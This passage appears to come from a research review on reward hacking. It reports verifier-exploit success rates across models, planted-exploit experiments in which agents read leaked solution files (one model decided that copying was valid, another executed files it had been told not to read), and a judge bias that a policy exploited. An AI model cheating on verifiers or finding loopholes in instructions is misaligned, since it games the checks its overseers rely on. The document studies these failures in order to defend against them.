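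All of these counts rely on a language model judge to separate cheating from honest work. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives. That check cannot reveal exploits that the judge mistook for honest solutions.

### Attackers who can read the verifier

For their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues first isolated the grading: the agent worked in one container, and the program copied only the listed output files into a fresh container, where the verifier ran. The loop then attacked and patched each verifier for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal Bench, the attacker and the fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model from the same family as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and the attacker could read the verifier throughout.

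Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The researchers had picked tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so these figures do not measure how common exploits are in general.

| State of the verifier | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
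|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Isolated grading only | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Opus still succeeded 63.1% of the time against the repaired verifiers when it could read their code. Without the code, the repair cut its success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%, which on its own would suggest that the verifiers were close to sound. On at least 54% of the tasks, Opus found an exploit when it could read the verifier but found none in three attempts when it couldn't. The gap was even larger on KernelBench, where 81.1% of its attacks with the code worked and none of those without it did.

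Exploits can therefore remain even when ordinary attempts find none. The choice of test also affects how useful further repair appears. After the fifth round, the success rate without hints hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at that rate might have stopped there. But the success rate with the code fell by another ten points over the next ten rounds.

It is less clear which figure should worry a designer. The 12.1% seems more relevant to training, where the policy cannot read its verifier, but a policy gets far more than three attempts per task. Neither figure measures exposure, because both attackers were told to cheat. The figure with the code is better read as a measure of how much is left to find, and the 12.1% as how much an attacker finds quickly.

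Luna had read the same code as Opus, so lack of access cannot explain the exploits Luna left behind. It may have missed them, run out of rounds, or been unable to write a patch that spared honest solutions. The last reason probably explains only a small part of what remained. When the researchers removed all the checks that protect honest solutions, Opus's success rate with the code fell only a little further, to 57.5%.

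### How much depends on the attacker

Attack success rates against the same repaired verifiers vary considerably by attacker. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after the last round, first when attackers had no hints and then when they had the verifier's code. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and the researchers used 155 of them.

| Attacker | Terminal Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
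|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8 / 49.3 | 0 / 62.9 | 20.2 / 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1 / 63.1 | 0 / 81.1 | 35.1 / 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2 / 40.2 | 1.9 / 44.0 | 27.5 / 71.8 |

An attack success rate depends on both the verifier and the attacker, so a low rate for one model is little evidence of how another will do. On KernelBench with the code, a designer who had only Gemini 3.1 Pro would measure a 44% success rate, while Opus reached 81%. The ranking of models also changes with the task. Without hints, Gemini did worse than Opus everywhere except KernelBench, and on SETA it did better than GPT-5.6-Sol.

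The loop's own attacker matters in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the verifier's code from Luna during the repairs, Opus's final success rate with the code was 91.2%, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without hints, Opus's success rate was 26.8% after two rounds, and thirteen more rounds lowered it only to 25.8%. The blind loop cost about a third as much as the full one, probably because many of its runs stopped early. It could find no more exploits in verifiers that still let Opus cheat on 96% of the tasks.

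A single large repair was not an adequate substitute for repeated search. The researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated verifier, from at most 45 attempts, and had the fixer patch them all at once. With the usual checks on the patch, Opus's attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time when it could read the code. Without those checks, they succeeded 72.5% of the time, but honest success fell to 83.0%.

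One programming task suggests why repeated search helps. Both methods added tests that the agent could not edit, but at first both left in place an outside helper that the tests relied on. The next attack in the repeated search exploited that helper, and the fixer replaced it, while the single repair had no further attack to expose the problem. The repeated search also cost six times as much as the single repair, so some of its advantage may come simply from more searching.

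### Counting the honest solutions too

Judging verifiers only by attack success would favour one that rejects everything, so Zeng and colleagues put each patch through three checks. A model reviews whether the patch changes what the task requires, the program replays a stored set of honest solutions, and a fresh solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier. Without these checks, the share of Opus's honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% for the full loop. Most of the drop came in the first two rounds, which brought the share down to 74.8%.

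Stored solutions alone cannot show that a patch still accepts valid work. In a task about an image classifier, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but a fresh solver then wrote a valid program that failed the check because it needed a file the patched system no longer copied across. The fixer restored the file and kept the new defence.

Even with outside attackers, the measurement depends on a model recognizing the hack, because an attack counts as successful only if GPT-5.6-Sol agrees that it was one. If Opus earned the reward by something like the padding in Kezendirane's clerical task and Sol judged it acceptable, the attack success rate would not include it.

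### Planting exploits on purpose

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to detect reward hacking without a judge. The designer adds a known exploit to an existing task, along with a program that applies a fixed rule to detect every use of it.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied this to 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident, and logged any access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model opened the planted files.

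| Added instruction | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid using a possible information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Do not read this folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

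The second row most closely matches the situation of a designer who has not recognised an exploit and can only ask the agent not to cheat. That request roughly halved the use of the planted files for four of the models, but Gemini used them more often than before. In one run, Gemini considered whether copying the reference solution might be the vulnerability in question and decided that copying it was valid problem-solving.

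Naming the exploit worked much better, though not perfectly. GLM-5.2, which had instructions not to read the folder's contents, reasoned in one run that executing the files was still allowed. This is a small example of the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem described on Arbital.

The first row probably includes some agents that saw nothing wrong with reading the files. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but does not explicitly forbid reading them. After one such run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the work without them.

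In other respects the rates are too low. Roth and colleagues point out that the logging software detects only the planted exploits, so an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest. Results for one planted exploit also don't carry over to another. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie's programming problems, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

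Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. Like ImpossibleBench, the exercise measures what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Planted flaws can also test the detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues, whose work on written grading criteria came up earlier, gave a language-model judge a known weakness and then trained a small policy against it. The reward was

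reward = score from the ordinary judge + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. Because the program records the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the bonus rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

Each feature was tested on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, for eight runs in total. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier with features that already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two runs, one with blessings as the feature and one with layout, the policy never started exploiting the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

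The researchers then gave several detectors the training logs of the six hacked runs, but not the separate scores or any information about the planted bias. Two simple monitors that examined answers one training step at a time missed the same three runs, all on medical questions. Showing one of the monitors the reward did not help. An agent that could search the logs, compare early answers with late ones and run its own calculations detected hacking in all six runs. On average, its best version placed the start of the hacking 20 steps from the reference point.

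General coding agents with the same access also found all six, but some got the timing badly wrong. Claude Opus placed the start of one run 180 steps too early.

A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, and the exploit becomes obvious only when nearly every answer starts doing it. The monitors and the agents had access to the same runs, so the difference came from which comparisons they made. This is encouraging for repair loops, which could search their training logs in the same way. But each run had one simple, planted bias, and every run contained hacking, so the results don't show how well the agent handles several biases at once or how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

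The same experiment shows that an outside measure can share the judge's weakness. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7 on a test with instructions that a program can check, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bias scored slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model favored some of the same habits that the policy had learned to exploit.

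### Estimating the number of unseen exploits

Designers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose a designer plants 10 exploits, and the reward writer flags 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the writer also catches 80% of the real exploits, there are 15 real ones, and 3 are still unseen.

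The weak point is the assumption that planted and real exploits are found at equal rates. Critics of Mills's method objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the writer in this example catches only 40% of real exploits, there are 30 in total and 18 are unseen. Somebody has to think of an exploit before planting it, so planted exploits are unlikely to resemble the ones a designer most needs to count.

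*Capture-recapture* avoids planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. In software inspection, two reviewers take the place of the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 exploits in a reward function, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's exploits. If the second reviewer also found half of all the exploits, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different exploits, so an estimated five were missed by both reviewers.

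Both reviewers have to examine the same version of the reward. Successive rounds of a repair loop can't serve as the two reviews, because each patch changes the number of exploits. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded reports describe the same exploit. If that person misses a match, m is too small and the estimate is too high.

### Why a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low

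The formula assumes that an exploit one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the reward contains ten more exploits that neither reviewer can recognise. The lists would still have 20 and 15 entries with ten in common, so the estimate would still be 30 exploits in total and five unseen, when there would really be 40 in total and 15 unseen. The estimate stays the same however many such exploits there are, because they never appear on either list.

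A partial blind spot distorts the estimate nearly as much. Suppose two models each miss 8% of exploits, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models on another task. Out of 100 exploits, each model should find 92, with about 89 in common, and together they should miss about five. The formula estimates a total of about 95.4, but the two lists already contain 95.2. The estimated total is only about 5% too low, yet it leaves out nearly all the exploits that neither model found.

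Reviewers who never confer can also produce this error, because some exploits are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Models may add to the error by ending their search too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open-weight models on files with a known number of security flaws. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 39% when there were nine. If two such reviewers listed the same four most obvious flaws out of nine, the formula would estimate that there were four in total and none left to find.

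Estimates from real inspections also tend to be too low. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had each searched requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined the lists of different inspectors to estimate the number of defects, then compared the estimates with the true numbers. Most were too low. With two or three inspectors, none of the six formulas they tried was accurate enough to recommend. With three, even one of the better formulas, which accounts for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates 27% too low.

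Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. To make a similar correction for reward functions, a designer would need some reward functions whose exploits were all known.

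Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors. Four models would probably not be enough, because the error correlation Kohli found makes them equivalent to only about 1.8 independent reviewers.

The method can still be useful as a warning. In simulations of code inspections, El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) found that using the two-reviewer estimate to decide whether to hold a second inspection worked better than never holding one (*Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*). If two models' lists of exploits barely overlap, there are probably many more to find, and the designer should keep searching. If the lists are almost identical, the models may have found everything or may share the same blind spot, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

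Making the reviewers less alike may help. For example, one model could read the code, another could attack the verifier, and a person could watch the trained policy. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of defect find fewer of the same ones, which raises the estimate and may make it too high. An estimate that is too high is the safer mistake for a designer deciding whether to stop, because it leads to some extra searching, whereas one that is too low leaves exploits in the reward.
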